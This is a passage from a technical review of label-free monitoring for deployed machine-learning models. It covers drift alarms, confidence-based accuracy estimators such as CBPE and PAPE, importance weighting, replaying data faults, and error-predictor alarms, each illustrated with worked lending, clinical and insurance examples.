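| A timer, every 60 cases | 86.3% | 54.2% |
| DDM | 82.4% | 61.2% |
| ADWIN | 82.3% | 63.2% |
| D3 with a Hoeffding tree | 86.6% | 63.7% |
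| IBDD | 86.7% | 59.8% |

On electricity prices, the timer improved accuracy by ten points, more than either supervised detector did. Repeating the last label is right 84.8% of the time on this stream, so a model that forgets quickly does well whether or not the data have drifted. The timer beat both DDM and ADWIN on eight of the 11 streams with naive Bayes, but on only four with the Hoeffding tree. A gain in accuracy after alarms is therefore weak evidence that the detector found drift.

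The insect stream is a partial exception. It contains five known changes, and the timer added only 0.6 points, while the detectors added 6 to 10. The detectors may have done better because their alarms were well timed, or because they restarted the model less often. Restarting every 60 cases is probably too often for a problem with 33 inputs and six classes. A better control would restart the model at random moments, the same number of times as the detector did.

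Lukats and colleagues had already found a link between frequent alarms and better scores. They ran seven unsupervised detectors, with many settings each, on 11 real streams. Accuracy generally rose with the number of alarms, up to the point where the classifier had too little data left to learn from. IBDD, which can raise a new alarm immediately after the last one, achieved the highest accuracy on five streams. On the insect stream with known changes, however, it was one of the worst at finding them. These are the results for four of the detectors there, each with its best setting:

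| Detector | Cases between false alarms | Average delay, in cases | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 20,664 | 92 | 60% |
| SPLL | 5,185 | 133 | 20% |
| BNDM | 4,927 | 146 | 0% |
| IBDD | 2,451 | 211 | 40% |

Lukats and colleagues combined these figures into one score, the time between false alarms divided by the delay and multiplied by the share of changes detected. The correlation between this score and accuracy across each detector's settings ranged from −0.47 to 0.47, which supports Gower-Winter and colleagues' objection. The score also has a weakness, because it ranked D3 first by a wide margin for its rare false alarms, although D3 missed three of the five changes. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms favoured detectors that raise few alarms.

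Gower-Winter and colleagues also say that it is often infeasible to check whether a detected drift was real. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* partly avoids this problem by injecting known changes into real streams. The lender can also check old alarms once its loans mature. It may never learn exactly when the population changed, but it can find out whether the default rate among approved borrowers rose after each alarm.

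These accuracy results all measure how well a model adapts when labels arrive immediately, so they bear only indirectly on alarms in a blind period. Retraining on recent outcomes made detectors look unnecessary, but a lender that waits 12 months for labels can't retrain on last week's outcomes. Even a modest delay in learning lowered accuracy in the experiment, where the adaptive forest fell from 89.4% to 69.7% on forest-cover data when it could learn only every 5,000 cases.

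### Alarms while accuracy held steady

For a blind period, the more relevant studies compare input alarms with performance measured later. In an early one, *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) monitored three models that forecast average sales over the next seven days, so they could score each forecast a week later. They hoped that a drift test would warn of a fall in performance.

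Every KS test in the study was highly significant, but none was operationally meaningful. The windows were so large that a KS distance of 0.0033 was enough to raise an alarm for the smallest dataset, and 0.0005 for the largest. On one day, the distance between the forecasts and those from the training period was 0.065, about 20 times the 0.0033 threshold, but forecast errors stayed stable. With 1,000 cases in each window, the same distance would barely have raised an alarm.

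This is good evidence that a statistically significant test result can be a useless alarm. But it can't show whether drift would have predicted a real failure, because none occurred. The data covered between one and just under four weeks, and the models had been trained that same month.

Kore and colleagues studied a much larger disturbance, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario and a model for detecting 14 conditions. Their monitor combined a compressed version of each image with the model's outputs and compared 500 images from each of two 30-day periods. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay, but the model's AUC, averaged over the conditions, hardly changed.

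The researchers present this as a success for input monitoring, since a change that was obvious to radiologists didn't appear in the performance figures. For someone monitoring for lost accuracy, the alarm came without a measured loss. Neither interpretation is fully reliable. The 14 conditions didn't include COVID-19, so the AUC couldn't show how the model handled it, and software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. The average AUC also hid changes in performance on individual conditions, which varied more than the average in the researchers' simulated shifts.

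The monitor's sensitivity also varied by age group. In those simulations, it detected the change when 5% of the images were replaced with ones from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it did so only when 30% were replaced. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, and they warn that such a monitor may protect some groups better than others.

### Eleven years against one reference

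Solozobov's study of 1.37 million loans, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, also tests a fixed reference over a long period. Solozobov trained a credit model on 2008 loans from the lender Lending Club and compared each later year, up to 2018, with 2008. Four monitors tracked the inputs and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. A composite score added up the weights of the monitors that had crossed their thresholds.

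| Year | PSI of the inputs | Composite score | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.51 | 0.583 | 13% |
| 2011 | 1.40 | 0.833 | 15% |
| 2013 | 1.89 | 1.000 | 16% |
| 2016 | 1.39 | 1.000 | 24% |
| 2018 | 1.96 | 1.000 | 25% |

The inputs exceeded the study's PSI threshold of 0.25 in the first year and stayed above it. From 2012 all four monitors were in alarm and the composite score stayed at its maximum, although Solozobov had added no artificial drift to these data. In the runs with added noise, the composite score changed only in 2011, because after that it was already at its maximum. The PSI values still changed, by as much as 1.84, so a team with a long-lived reference should watch those values and how fast they change.

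Solozobov calls the design a stress test, since few lenders would leave a model and its reference untouched for a decade. The study doesn't measure the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether the alarms were right. The drift may have been harmful, since the default rate roughly doubled, but the PSI of the inputs fell between 2013 and 2016, while the default rate rose by half. Either way, nobody can use a score that stays at its maximum for seven years to decide when to act. Singh notes that engineers who receive constant alerts start to ignore them or switch them off.

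### Newer tests of alarms against harm

Two studies from late 2026 compare alarms with lost accuracy more directly. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) set three monitors of a radio-network model to a 5% false alarm rate under one signal condition, then changed the conditions. It counted a window as harmful if the model's error was at least 1.5 times the normal level, and as benign if the error was at most 1.2 times that level.

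| What the monitor watched | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in benign windows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 38% | 31% |
| The model's internal activations | 58% | 34% |
| The model's estimation error | 82% | 9% |

If half of all windows were harmful, an input alarm would raise the probability of harm from 50% to only 55%. The input monitor raised alarms in 43% of windows in one benign condition, but in 13% of windows in a condition where the model had become much worse.

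*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason using chest X-rays. The researchers altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ran two classifiers on them. A monitor of the classifiers' internal representation raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of five of their outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then changed the representation only in directions that a classifier's final layer ignores, which left every output the same. The representation monitor raised an alarm all six times and the output monitor never did. The representation monitor had correctly detected a change, but that change couldn't have affected any prediction.

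They also tested which signals could predict how much harm an unfamiliar kind of alteration would do. They measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The shift in the average predicted probability was the best predictor, with less than half the error of guessing the average harm. The representation measures did no better than that guess.

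The ranking changed with the definition of harm. For losses in AUC and F1, a representation measure came first, and the shift in probabilities did worse than the simple guess. A team therefore has to decide which kind of loss it cares about before it can tell whether an alarm tracks it. The alterations were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the study's quality standard. But two further models that met the standard set for them showed the same separation between detectable and harmful changes.

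### What input monitoring is good for

The strongest reason to watch inputs is that a data feed may break. Suppose the lender's supplier starts to send monthly incomes instead of annual ones. An applicant who earns $40,000 now appears to earn $3,333, and every new income is lower than every old one. If nothing had changed, five new incomes would all be above or all be below five old ones in only 2 of 252 comparisons, so the lender could detect the fault within five applications, a year before the first label. Eck and colleagues give a changed sensor unit as a reason to monitor models that predict machine failures, but they report no such incident. The case for watching inputs rests mainly on this kind of arithmetic, and it applies to gross faults. A fault that affects 1% of incomes would take far longer to find, and the lender couldn't tell from the alarm alone whether the feed or the population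 had changed.

Input monitoring can also identify unfamiliar cases before anyone acts on a prediction. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) compares each recording's embedding with the regions where the training data lie, and withholds unfamiliar recordings from automatic processing. Alert rates were often high on recordings from new sources, and both genuine and fake speech triggered alerts. This supports the claim that such monitors find unfamiliar cases, but they also hold back many genuine recordings.

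Kore and colleagues make a related argument for hospitals whose labels arrive late or cost money. These hospitals can use drift alarms to decide when to collect new labels and retest the model, instead of paying for constant testing. The proposal is reasonable, but the experiments measured only whether alarms occurred, not whether retesting after alarms finds failures sooner than testing at fixed intervals.

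Weighting each input by its importance to the model should reduce irrelevant alarms. Suppose the lender's model gives debts a weight of 0.5, income 0.3, employment 0.19 and the applicant's web browser 0.01. A new browser version produces a PSI of 0.45 for that input, above the usual threshold of 0.2, while the others stay at 0.02 or 0.03. The weighted sum is about 0.03. The lender would need a lower threshold for the weighted sum, because a serious shift in debts alone, with a PSI of 0.25, would raise it only to about 0.13.

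The best evidence for weighting is indirect. Badea and colleagues' output monitor ignored changes that couldn't affect predictions, as importance weights are meant to do, but they didn't test weights on individual inputs. Weights also reflect which inputs mattered when the model was trained, so they would hide a fault in an input that the model barely uses today but that its next version may rely on. They wouldn't have helped in the mental-health simulation either, because the most important inputs didn't change.

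## Can accuracy be estimated from the model's own confidence?

Even a reliable input alarm measures drift in units such as PSI, which don't convert into lost accuracy. Classifiers that output probabilities allow a more direct estimate of accuracy, because each probability implies how often the prediction should be right.

### Four patients

Suppose the clinic's model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays gives calibrated probabilities. Four patients arrive, and the model flags anyone whose probability of pneumonia is at least 0.5.

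| Probability of pneumonia | Prediction | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Pneumonia | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | Pneumonia | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | No pneumonia | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | No pneumonia | 0.9 |

The average of the last column, 0.825, is the accuracy the clinic should expect. This estimate is called the model's *average confidence*. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that, for a calibrated model, the estimate is right on average and converges on the true accuracy as cases accumulate.

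The same probabilities give an expected confusion matrix:

| | Has pneumonia | Doesn't have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Not flagged | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 |

Expected precision is 1.7/2, or 0.85, and expected recall is about 1.7/2.1, or 0.81. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) calls this method confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). It can estimate any metric computed from a confusion matrix, which is useful when the outcome is rare and accuracy is not very informative.

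CBPE can also give the probability of every possible result. For these four patients, there is a 45% chance that all the predictions are right and a 41% chance that exactly three are. The full calculation gives an expected recall of 0.84, counting recall as zero if nobody has pneumonia. This differs from the earlier 0.81 because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of two averages, but the difference shrinks as the batch grows. With 1,000 patients in the same mix, accuracy would fall between 80.2% and 84.8% in 95% of batches.

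During the lender's advertising campaign, the model's average confidence would have been a good estimate of its accuracy. The model predicts repayment for every approved borrower, with 96% confidence for salaried workers and 90% for the self-employed. When the self-employed share of borrowers rises from 20% to 50%, average confidence and true accuracy both fall from 94.8% to 93.0%.

### When the probabilities are wrong

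Now suppose that another illness starts to cause similar shadows on the lungs, and that the first two patients' true probabilities of pneumonia fall to 0.6. Their X-rays look the same as before, so the model still outputs 0.9 and 0.8, and the estimate stays at 0.825. The accuracy to expect is now

$$\frac{0.6 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9}{4} = 0.70$$

The estimate of precision is even further off, at 0.85 when the true value is 0.60. The interval for 1,000 patients still runs from 80.2% to 84.8%, so it doesn't reveal the error, and more patients would only narrow it around the wrong number. This is concept drift with unchanged inputs, which no estimate can detect without labels.

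Calibration can also fail when $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on one population often lose their calibration under covariate shift. Suppose the lender had a cruder model that gave every borrower a 5.2% probability of default. That model is calibrated on the reference data, because 5.2% of those borrowers default. After the campaign, 7% of borrowers default, so accuracy falls to 93%, but average confidence stays at 94.8%.

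Neural networks are often too confident from the start. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) add in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that this overconfidence is often worse when some classes are rare. If 95% of patients are healthy, a single correction to the model's confidence can look good overall but be badly wrong for sick patients. Their tool, MOVAL, therefore adjusts confidence separately for each class and then combines several adjusted scores.

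### Thresholds, differences and weights

Several methods don't assume that the probabilities are accurate. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from the same paper by Garg and colleagues as the impossibility theorem, uses only a confidence cutoff. Suppose the clinic's model is right on 90% of the reference cases. ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.62. If 85% of this month's cases exceed 0.62, ATC estimates 85% accuracy. Inflated scores don't change the estimate as long as they keep the cases in the same order. But ATC assumes that the share of cases above the cutoff will keep matching the share of correct predictions, and nothing guarantees that.

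Difference of confidences (DoC) estimates accuracy from the change in a model's average confidence. The team draws many deliberately unbalanced samples from its reference data, for example with too many elderly patients. For each sample, it records the model's accuracy and how far average confidence differs from the reference level, then fits a line relating the two. Suppose accuracy falls by 1.5 points for each point of lost confidence. If the model was 90% accurate on the reference data and average confidence has since dropped by four points, DoC estimates an accuracy of 84%. The method depends on the real shift resembling the artificial ones.

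Importance weighting doesn't use confidence at all. It scores the model on the labelled reference cases, but gives more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{production}}(x)}{P_{\text{reference}}(x)}, \qquad \text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

The last term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. After the advertising campaign, a salaried borrower gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a self-employed borrower gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Among 1,000 reference loans, the model predicted correctly for 768 salaried borrowers and 180 self-employed ones. The estimated accuracy is (768 × 0.625 + 180 × 2.5)/1,000 = 93%, which is correct even for the cruder model.

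Weighting makes the estimate noisier. Half of the total weight now rests on 200 loans, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as an unweighted one from 640 loans. And if a new kind of borrower is missing from the reference data, no set of weights can represent them.

### PAPE, step by step

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use importance weights to repair the calibration that CBPE needs. They call the method probabilistic adaptive performance estimation, or PAPE:

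1. Train a classifier to tell the reference cases from the production cases by their inputs, as the drift detector D3 does.
2. Turn its output $h(x)$, the probability that a case comes from production, into a weight for each reference case:

$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{reference}}}{n_{\text{production}}} \cdot \frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}$$

3. Fit a function $c$ that turns the deployed model's probability into the share of positive outcomes, using the labelled reference cases with these weights.
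4. Apply $c$ to the model's probabilities for the production cases.
5. Compute the expected accuracy, precision or other measure from the corrected probabilities, as in CBPE. The model's actual predictions stay the same.

In the example of the lender's cruder model, each window has 1,000 loans. Of the 1,300 salaried borrowers in the two windows, 500 come from production, so $h$ is 0.385 and the weight is 0.385/0.615, or 0.625. For the self-employed, $h$ is 500/700 and the weight is 2.5. In the reference data, 32 salaried and 20 self-employed borrowers defaulted, which gives a weighted default rate of (32 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5)/1,000, or 7%. So $c$ turns 5.2% into 7%, and the estimated accuracy is 93%.

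PAPE and importance weighting give the same answer when the model gives every case the same score. They can differ when the model outputs many scores, because PAPE pools reference cases with similar scores and then averages over the production cases. Białek and colleagues argue that this makes PAPE less noisy, and prove it when the inputs haven't shifted. However, the proof treats the corrected probabilities as exact, when a team has to fit them to the same limited set of labels. Another problem is that their formula for shifted inputs averages the weighted outcomes over production cases, whereas importance weighting averages them over reference cases. The choice between the two methods therefore has to be based on experiments.

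### How calibration error limits the estimation error

Białek and colleagues also prove that the error in estimated accuracy can't exceed the calibration error that remains in production. The argument is short. Among production cases with score $v$, let the true share of positives be $c(v) + \alpha_v$, so $\alpha_v$ is what the correction got wrong. If the model predicts "positive" for these cases, the estimate of their accuracy is off by $\alpha_v$. If it predicts "negative", the estimate is off by the same amount in the other direction. Averaging over all scores gives

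$$\left|\text{true accuracy} - \text{estimated accuracy}\right| \le \sum_v P(v)\,|\alpha_v|$$

The right-hand side is the calibration error. For the four patients it is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.125, which equals the gap between 0.825 and 0.70. The estimate is often closer to the true accuracy than the bound requires, because errors cancel. For example, if the patient at 0.9 had a true probability of 0.8 and the one at 0.1 had a true probability of zero, the estimated accuracy would still be right.

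Białek and colleagues say the bound covers precision, but the example of the four patients shows that the bound must be changed for that measure. The estimate of precision was off by 0.25, twice the overall calibration error. Precision depends only on the flagged patients, so its bound must use the calibration error among those patients, which is 0.25. The theorem doesn't cover F1.

A team can't compute the bound during a blind period, because measuring calibration in production requires labels. But the bound explains why the accuracy of confidence-based estimates depends on calibration. Kivimäki and colleagues also found this link in their 2024 simulations, where the errors of average confidence and competing methods often rose in proportion to the calibration error.

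### Two years of census data

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data from 2015 to 2018. They built 250 datasets, one for each of five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is employed, in each of the 50 states. They trained five kinds of model on each dataset's 2015 data, used the 2016 data as the reference, and divided the 2017 and 2018 data into chunks of 2,000 people. After they dropped models that did worse than random guessing and datasets with fewer than 6,000 reference cases, 959 combinations of model and dataset remained, with 36,557 chunks.

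For each chunk, they compared the estimated accuracy with the accuracy measured from the labels. They scaled the error by the standard error of accuracy in a chunk so that easy and hard datasets count equally. The last column below converts the results into percentage points for a model that is 80% accurate.

| Method | Average error in accuracy, scaled | Approximate error in points |
|---|---|---|
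| Assume no change since the reference data | 1.62 | 1.45 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Outcomes in a chunk vary by chance, so even an estimate equal to the true expected accuracy would miss the measured value by about 0.8 on this scale. PAPE therefore removed most of the avoidable error, but so did importance weighting, and the difference between them is about 0.06 points of accuracy, which few teams would notice. The changes in this data were also mostly small, since an estimate that assumed no change was off by only about 1.5 points. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how well either method works when accuracy falls sharply.

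A second test used eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tables in which the population differs between two parts of the data. These are the scaled errors:

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 2.11 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| ATC | 1.94 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| DoC | 1.74 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| CBPE | 1.79 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Importance weighting | 1.59 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| PAPE | 1.52 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

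PAPE again came first on every measure. ATC and DoC were designed only for accuracy, and the researchers had to extend them to AUC and F1, which probably explains why they did no better than assuming no change in three of those four comparisons. The shifts in TableShift need not be covariate shifts, so the result suggests that PAPE can tolerate some violation of its assumptions. But the researchers fitted all the estimators on labelled cases from both populations, so a lender whose new applicants have no labels yet would face a harder task.

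### Does the ranking hold elsewhere?

Three of PAPE's four authors work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software and covers the method in its documentation. Two of the three also co-wrote both papers led by Kivimäki. These ties don't make the results wrong, but some of the team's choices favoured PAPE. For instance, the team tried several recalibration functions for PAPE and CBPE and kept the one that gave the best overall results.

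In their 2024 study, Kivimäki and colleagues compared average confidence with more complex estimators, including ATC and DoC, on synthetic data under covariate shift. Average confidence, which earlier papers had treated as the baseline to beat, performed best in many cases, but the ranking of the methods was "heavily case-dependent". PAPE came later and wasn't among the methods compared, so the study doesn't contradict the census results. The findings do suggest that a team should rerun the comparison on its own historical data. The lender could take a year of matured loans, hide the labels, estimate each month's accuracy with several methods, and check which estimates came closest to the actual accuracy.

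In a trial on employment data from California, Białek and colleagues varied the size of the windows from 100 to 5,000 people. Every method's estimates were less accurate with smaller windows, and importance weighting had the largest decline.

According to NannyML's documentation page *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE)*, PAPE needs a constant $P(Y\mid X)$, enough data to estimate the weights and the calibration, and production cases that resemble cases in the reference data. Estimating the weights also becomes harder as the number of inputs grows, according to the paper. In the earlier example of a supplier that starts to send monthly incomes instead of annual ones, no reference borrower resembles the new borrowers. The classifier in step 1 would then separate the two windows perfectly, and the weights would be useless.

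### A broken join or a real change?

Data faults make importance weighting unreliable even when similar reference cases exist. Suppose 10% of a music service's subscribers are inactive. Half of the inactive subscribers and 10% of the active ones will cancel, or 14% overall. Then the join that attaches listening histories to subscriber records fails for a random half of subscribers, and the software fills in zero activity for them. The share of subscribers who appear inactive rises to 55%.

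Importance weighting would treat this as a change in the population. It would increase the weight of the inactive reference cases until they made up 55%, and predict that 32% of people will cancel. But nobody's behaviour has changed, and 14% will cancel. Because active people are now recorded as inactive, the relation between recorded inputs and outcomes has changed, even though people's real behaviour is still related to outcomes as it was before.

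Another method, optimal transport, makes the opposite assumption. It pairs each production case with a reference case so that the total distance between paired inputs is as small as possible, then copies the reference case's label. After a failed join, this correctly predicts that 14% of subscribers will cancel. But if subscribers really had stopped listening, 32% would cancel, and optimal transport would still predict 14%.

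Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured both failures with real data from a music service. They estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts cancellations after increasing the share of users with low activity, after setting activity to zero for a random half of the rows, and after doing both. The table gives the average error in these estimates, where F1 runs from 0 to 1.

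| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption about the cause was right. When both things happened, assuming no change beat the two methods.

The recorded inputs alone can't show which cause is at work, so Leest and colleagues use the records that data pipelines keep about their own operation. These can include whether a join succeeded for a row, how old a stored value was, and which version of the software computed it. Their method takes four steps:

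1. Compare these records between the reference data and production. A rise in failed joins, for example, identifies a fault.
2. Apply the same fault to the labelled reference data, by wiping the joined inputs in the same share of rows and filling the gaps as the live software does.
3. Estimate the change in the population only from data that the fault didn't touch, and weight the reference cases accordingly.
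4. Run the model on the altered reference inputs and score it against the known labels with those weights.

For the music service, 10% of the subscribers in the rows with successful joins would still be inactive, so step 3 would not change the weights. This works because the joins failed at random. If they failed mostly for new subscribers, the remaining rows would no longer represent all subscribers.

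In the main experiment, Leest and colleagues added simulated faults to real datasets whose populations already differed. These are the average errors, in percentage points, when the faults made inputs go missing:

| Method | TableShift (12 tasks), F1 | Cancellations, F1 | Loan defaults, F1 | Loan defaults, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 4.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 4.0 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
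| Optimal transport | 12.2 | 15.7 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Fault and population change together | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

The combined method was best almost everywhere. The exception in this table is the F1 score for loan defaults, where assuming no change did slightly better. Most of these tests optimistically assumed that the team had identified every fault. When four faults occurred together, the combined method beat importance weighting on every dataset and measure even when only one of them had been identified.

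The same technique can estimate how much a repair would help, by rerunning the test without one of the faults. In a simulated 12-week deployment of the cancellation model, the most visible fault in week 6 was a failed join that hit many rows, but fixing it would have helped little. Correcting a faulty table of payment types would have helped most. The estimates missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the real cancellation rate nearly doubled in a week. The labels that would reveal the fall took 37 days to arrive. Its cause is unknown, but the faults and weights that the method could reproduce didn't account for it.

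### Models that predict a number

Most regression models predict a single number, such as the length of a taxi trip in minutes, and give no probability from which to work out an expected error. *Direct loss estimation* fills this gap with a second model that learns the size of the first model's errors:

1. Run the deployed model $f$ on labelled reference cases that it wasn't trained on, and record each absolute error $|y - f(x)|$.
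2. Train a second model $g$ to predict that error from the inputs and the deployed model's prediction.
3. Average its predictions over the $n$ production cases:

$$\text{estimated mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(x_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose the forecasts are off by an average of 2 minutes for short trips and 6 minutes for long ones. If long trips rise from 20% to 50% of all trips, the estimated error rises from 2.8 to 4.0 minutes. The second model has to predict the absolute error, because signed errors would largely cancel when averaged. To estimate the root mean squared error, the team trains the second model on squared errors instead and takes the square root of its average prediction.

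Direct loss estimation makes the same assumption as the methods for classifiers. If roadworks double the errors on short trips and the recorded inputs stay the same, the estimate stays the same too. (Models that predict errors can also drive alarms, which is a separate use.)

Kivimäki and colleagues describe a simpler option in their 2024 paper. A team can count a forecast as right if it falls within a tolerance, such as 3 minutes, and train a second model to output the probability that it does. Averaging these probabilities, as before, estimates the share of acceptable forecasts, but a forecast 4 minutes off counts the same as one 40 minutes off.

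Replaying data faults also works for regression. Leest and colleagues included a model that predicts trip durations, and measured its error on a logarithmic scale where 0.01 is about 1% of the duration. When faults changed how the pipeline computed some inputs, estimates of the model's mean absolute error were off by 0.131 if they assumed no change and by 0.128 if they used importance weighting. Reproducing the fault and the population change together reduced the estimation error to 0.014.

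### A radio receiver that can check itself

The error monitor in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, which did much better than the input monitor, works because the receiver gets a noisy measurement of the right answer almost immediately. It doesn't require $P(Y\mid X)$ to be constant.

A phone's signal changes on its way to the base station, as buildings reflect it and movement distorts it. The receiver has to estimate this distortion, called the channel, before it can decode the data. The phone therefore sends pilots, symbols the receiver already knows. Each received pilot measures the channel at that point, with random noise.

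The monitor hides some of the pilots from the model, which then estimates the channel at those points from the remaining pilots. If $\hat h$ is the model's estimate, $h$ the true channel and $\varepsilon$ the noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared gap between the estimate and the hidden pilot is

$$E\,|\hat h - (h + \varepsilon)|^2 = E\,|\hat h - h|^2 + \sigma^2$$

The model never saw the hidden pilots, so its error is independent of their noise, and the average squared gap has no term that mixes the two. The receiver can measure the noise variance $\sigma^2$ separately on parts of the signal where nobody is transmitting. If the average squared gap is 0.15 and the noise variance is 0.10, the model's mean squared error is 0.05. When most of the gap is noise, a small mistake in the noise estimate causes a large relative mistake in the result. Here, a noise estimate of 0.12 would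 give a mean squared error of 0.03, which is 40% too low.

The lender has no equivalent of a pilot. It would need an immediate reading of whether each borrower will repay, with errors of known size that are independent of the model's. A similar check could work in other settings where a cheap, noisy instrument measures the quantity the model predicts.

The study fed the error estimates into a CUSUM detector. With 100 windows of normal data for calibration, the detector met its false alarm target in 113 of 135 simulated settings. Most of the failures occurred because occasional extreme values made the chosen thresholds too low. Thresholds that allowed for such values met the target in 128 settings, and in all 135 with 200 calibration windows. Consecutive windows in these tests came from unrelated phones, so a phone that stays in a bad location for a long time could cause more false alarms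 than the tests showed.

The monitored error also differs from the error that matters in use. In normal operation the model uses all the pilots, and the receiver needs channel estimates at the points that carry data, not at the pilots. The study gives a limit on the gap between the two errors, but part of that limit depends on a quantity that nobody can measure during deployment. A smaller error also doesn't always mean better reception. In one test, a receiver that kept switching to the method with the lowest estimated error failed to decode 33% to 39% of data blocks, compared with 16% to 17% when it used a conventional method throughout. Using a statistic that also accounted for the direction of the errors reduced the failures to between 19% and 20%.

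## Can a second model detect the first model's errors?

Direct loss estimation uses a second model to estimate the average size of the first model's errors. A second model can also be used to trigger an alarm, which is easier because it only has to separate cases with large errors from the rest. Amoukou and colleagues built such an alarm in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) by running Podkopaev and Ramdas's test on the output of an error predictor.

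The approach suits a model that works well overall but poorly on certain groups, since finding those groups may be easier than predicting their outcomes. It adds little to a calibrated classifier, whose probabilities already give the chance that each prediction is wrong. It wouldn't help the lender much either, because the lender's errors are its defaults, and an error predictor would have to predict those better than the original model does.

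### From predicted errors to an alarm

Consider an insurer whose model predicts the final cost of injury claims. Claims can take two years to settle, so the insurer has labels only for old ones. The method has five steps:

1. Train the error predictor on settled claims, so that it predicts the size of the cost model's error from the details of the claim.
2. On other settled claims, choose two thresholds. One, $q$, defines a large error, such as $5,000. The other is the predicted error above which the monitor flags a claim. Try many pairs, discard those for which more than 20% of the flagged claims had small errors, and keep the pair that catches the most large errors.
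3. Flag new claims as they arrive, and track the share flagged since deployment.
4. From this share, subtract the share of reference claims that the monitor flagged wrongly and a margin for chance. The result, $L_t$, is a lower bound on the share of new claims with large errors. The margin comes partly from a confidence sequence, so the insurer can check the bound after every claim.
5. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \tau$, where $U$ is an upper bound on the share of large errors in the reference data and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

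Suppose 20% of the reference claims have large errors. The monitor flags 16% of the reference claims, 14% with large errors and 2% with small ones, so it catches 70% of the large errors and one flag in eight is wrong. Months later, it flags 30% of new claims. If wrong flags are still no more than 2% of all claims, at least 28% of the new claims have large errors.

The guarantee rests on that "if". Write $E$ for the true error and $S=1$ for a flagged claim, with $P_0$ as the reference distribution and $P_k$ as the distribution of the $k$-th new claim. The assumption is that at every time $t$,

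$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(S=1,\;E\le q)\;\le\;P_0(S=1,\;E\le q)$$

The monitor may flag some claims on which the first model's error is small. The share of all claims that fall into this group, averaged since deployment, must never be higher than it was in the reference data. If this holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds.

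This strict test isn't very sensitive, because it ignores the large errors that the monitor doesn't flag. If the monitor keeps catching 70% of large errors, the true share of large errors must rise from 20% to nearly 29% before the test can raise an alarm, even with unlimited data. Amoukou and colleagues therefore add a more sensitive test. It compares $L_t$ with the share of reference claims that were both flagged and badly wrong (14% in the example). With enough data, this test raises an alarm as soon as the true share passes 20%.

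The sensitive test has a narrower guarantee, which covers only the large errors that the monitor flags. If flagged large errors rise from 14% to 17% of claims while unflagged ones fall from 6% to 3%, the test can raise an alarm even though the cost model's overall rate of large errors is still 20%.

### Weak error predictors can still be useful

Amoukou and colleagues tested the idea on datasets about house prices, bicycle hire, home-equity credit and health. They removed most or all of a group from the main model's training data, such as 80% of the cases above the median of one input, so that the model would handle that group badly. They then gradually reintroduced those cases in simulated production.

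The error predictors estimated the size of errors poorly, explaining less than 30% of the variation (R-squared below 0.3). They were better at picking out large errors. With suitable thresholds, they caught 40% to 90% of these in the reference data, and fewer than 20% of their flags were wrong. In production, they caught a similar proportion of large errors, and the share of flags that were wrong was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

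The researchers then ran the sensitive test on 7,273 simulated shifts and compared it with a simpler test that tracks the average predicted error. They counted a shift as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm given the true errors.

| | Sensitive test | Average predicted error |
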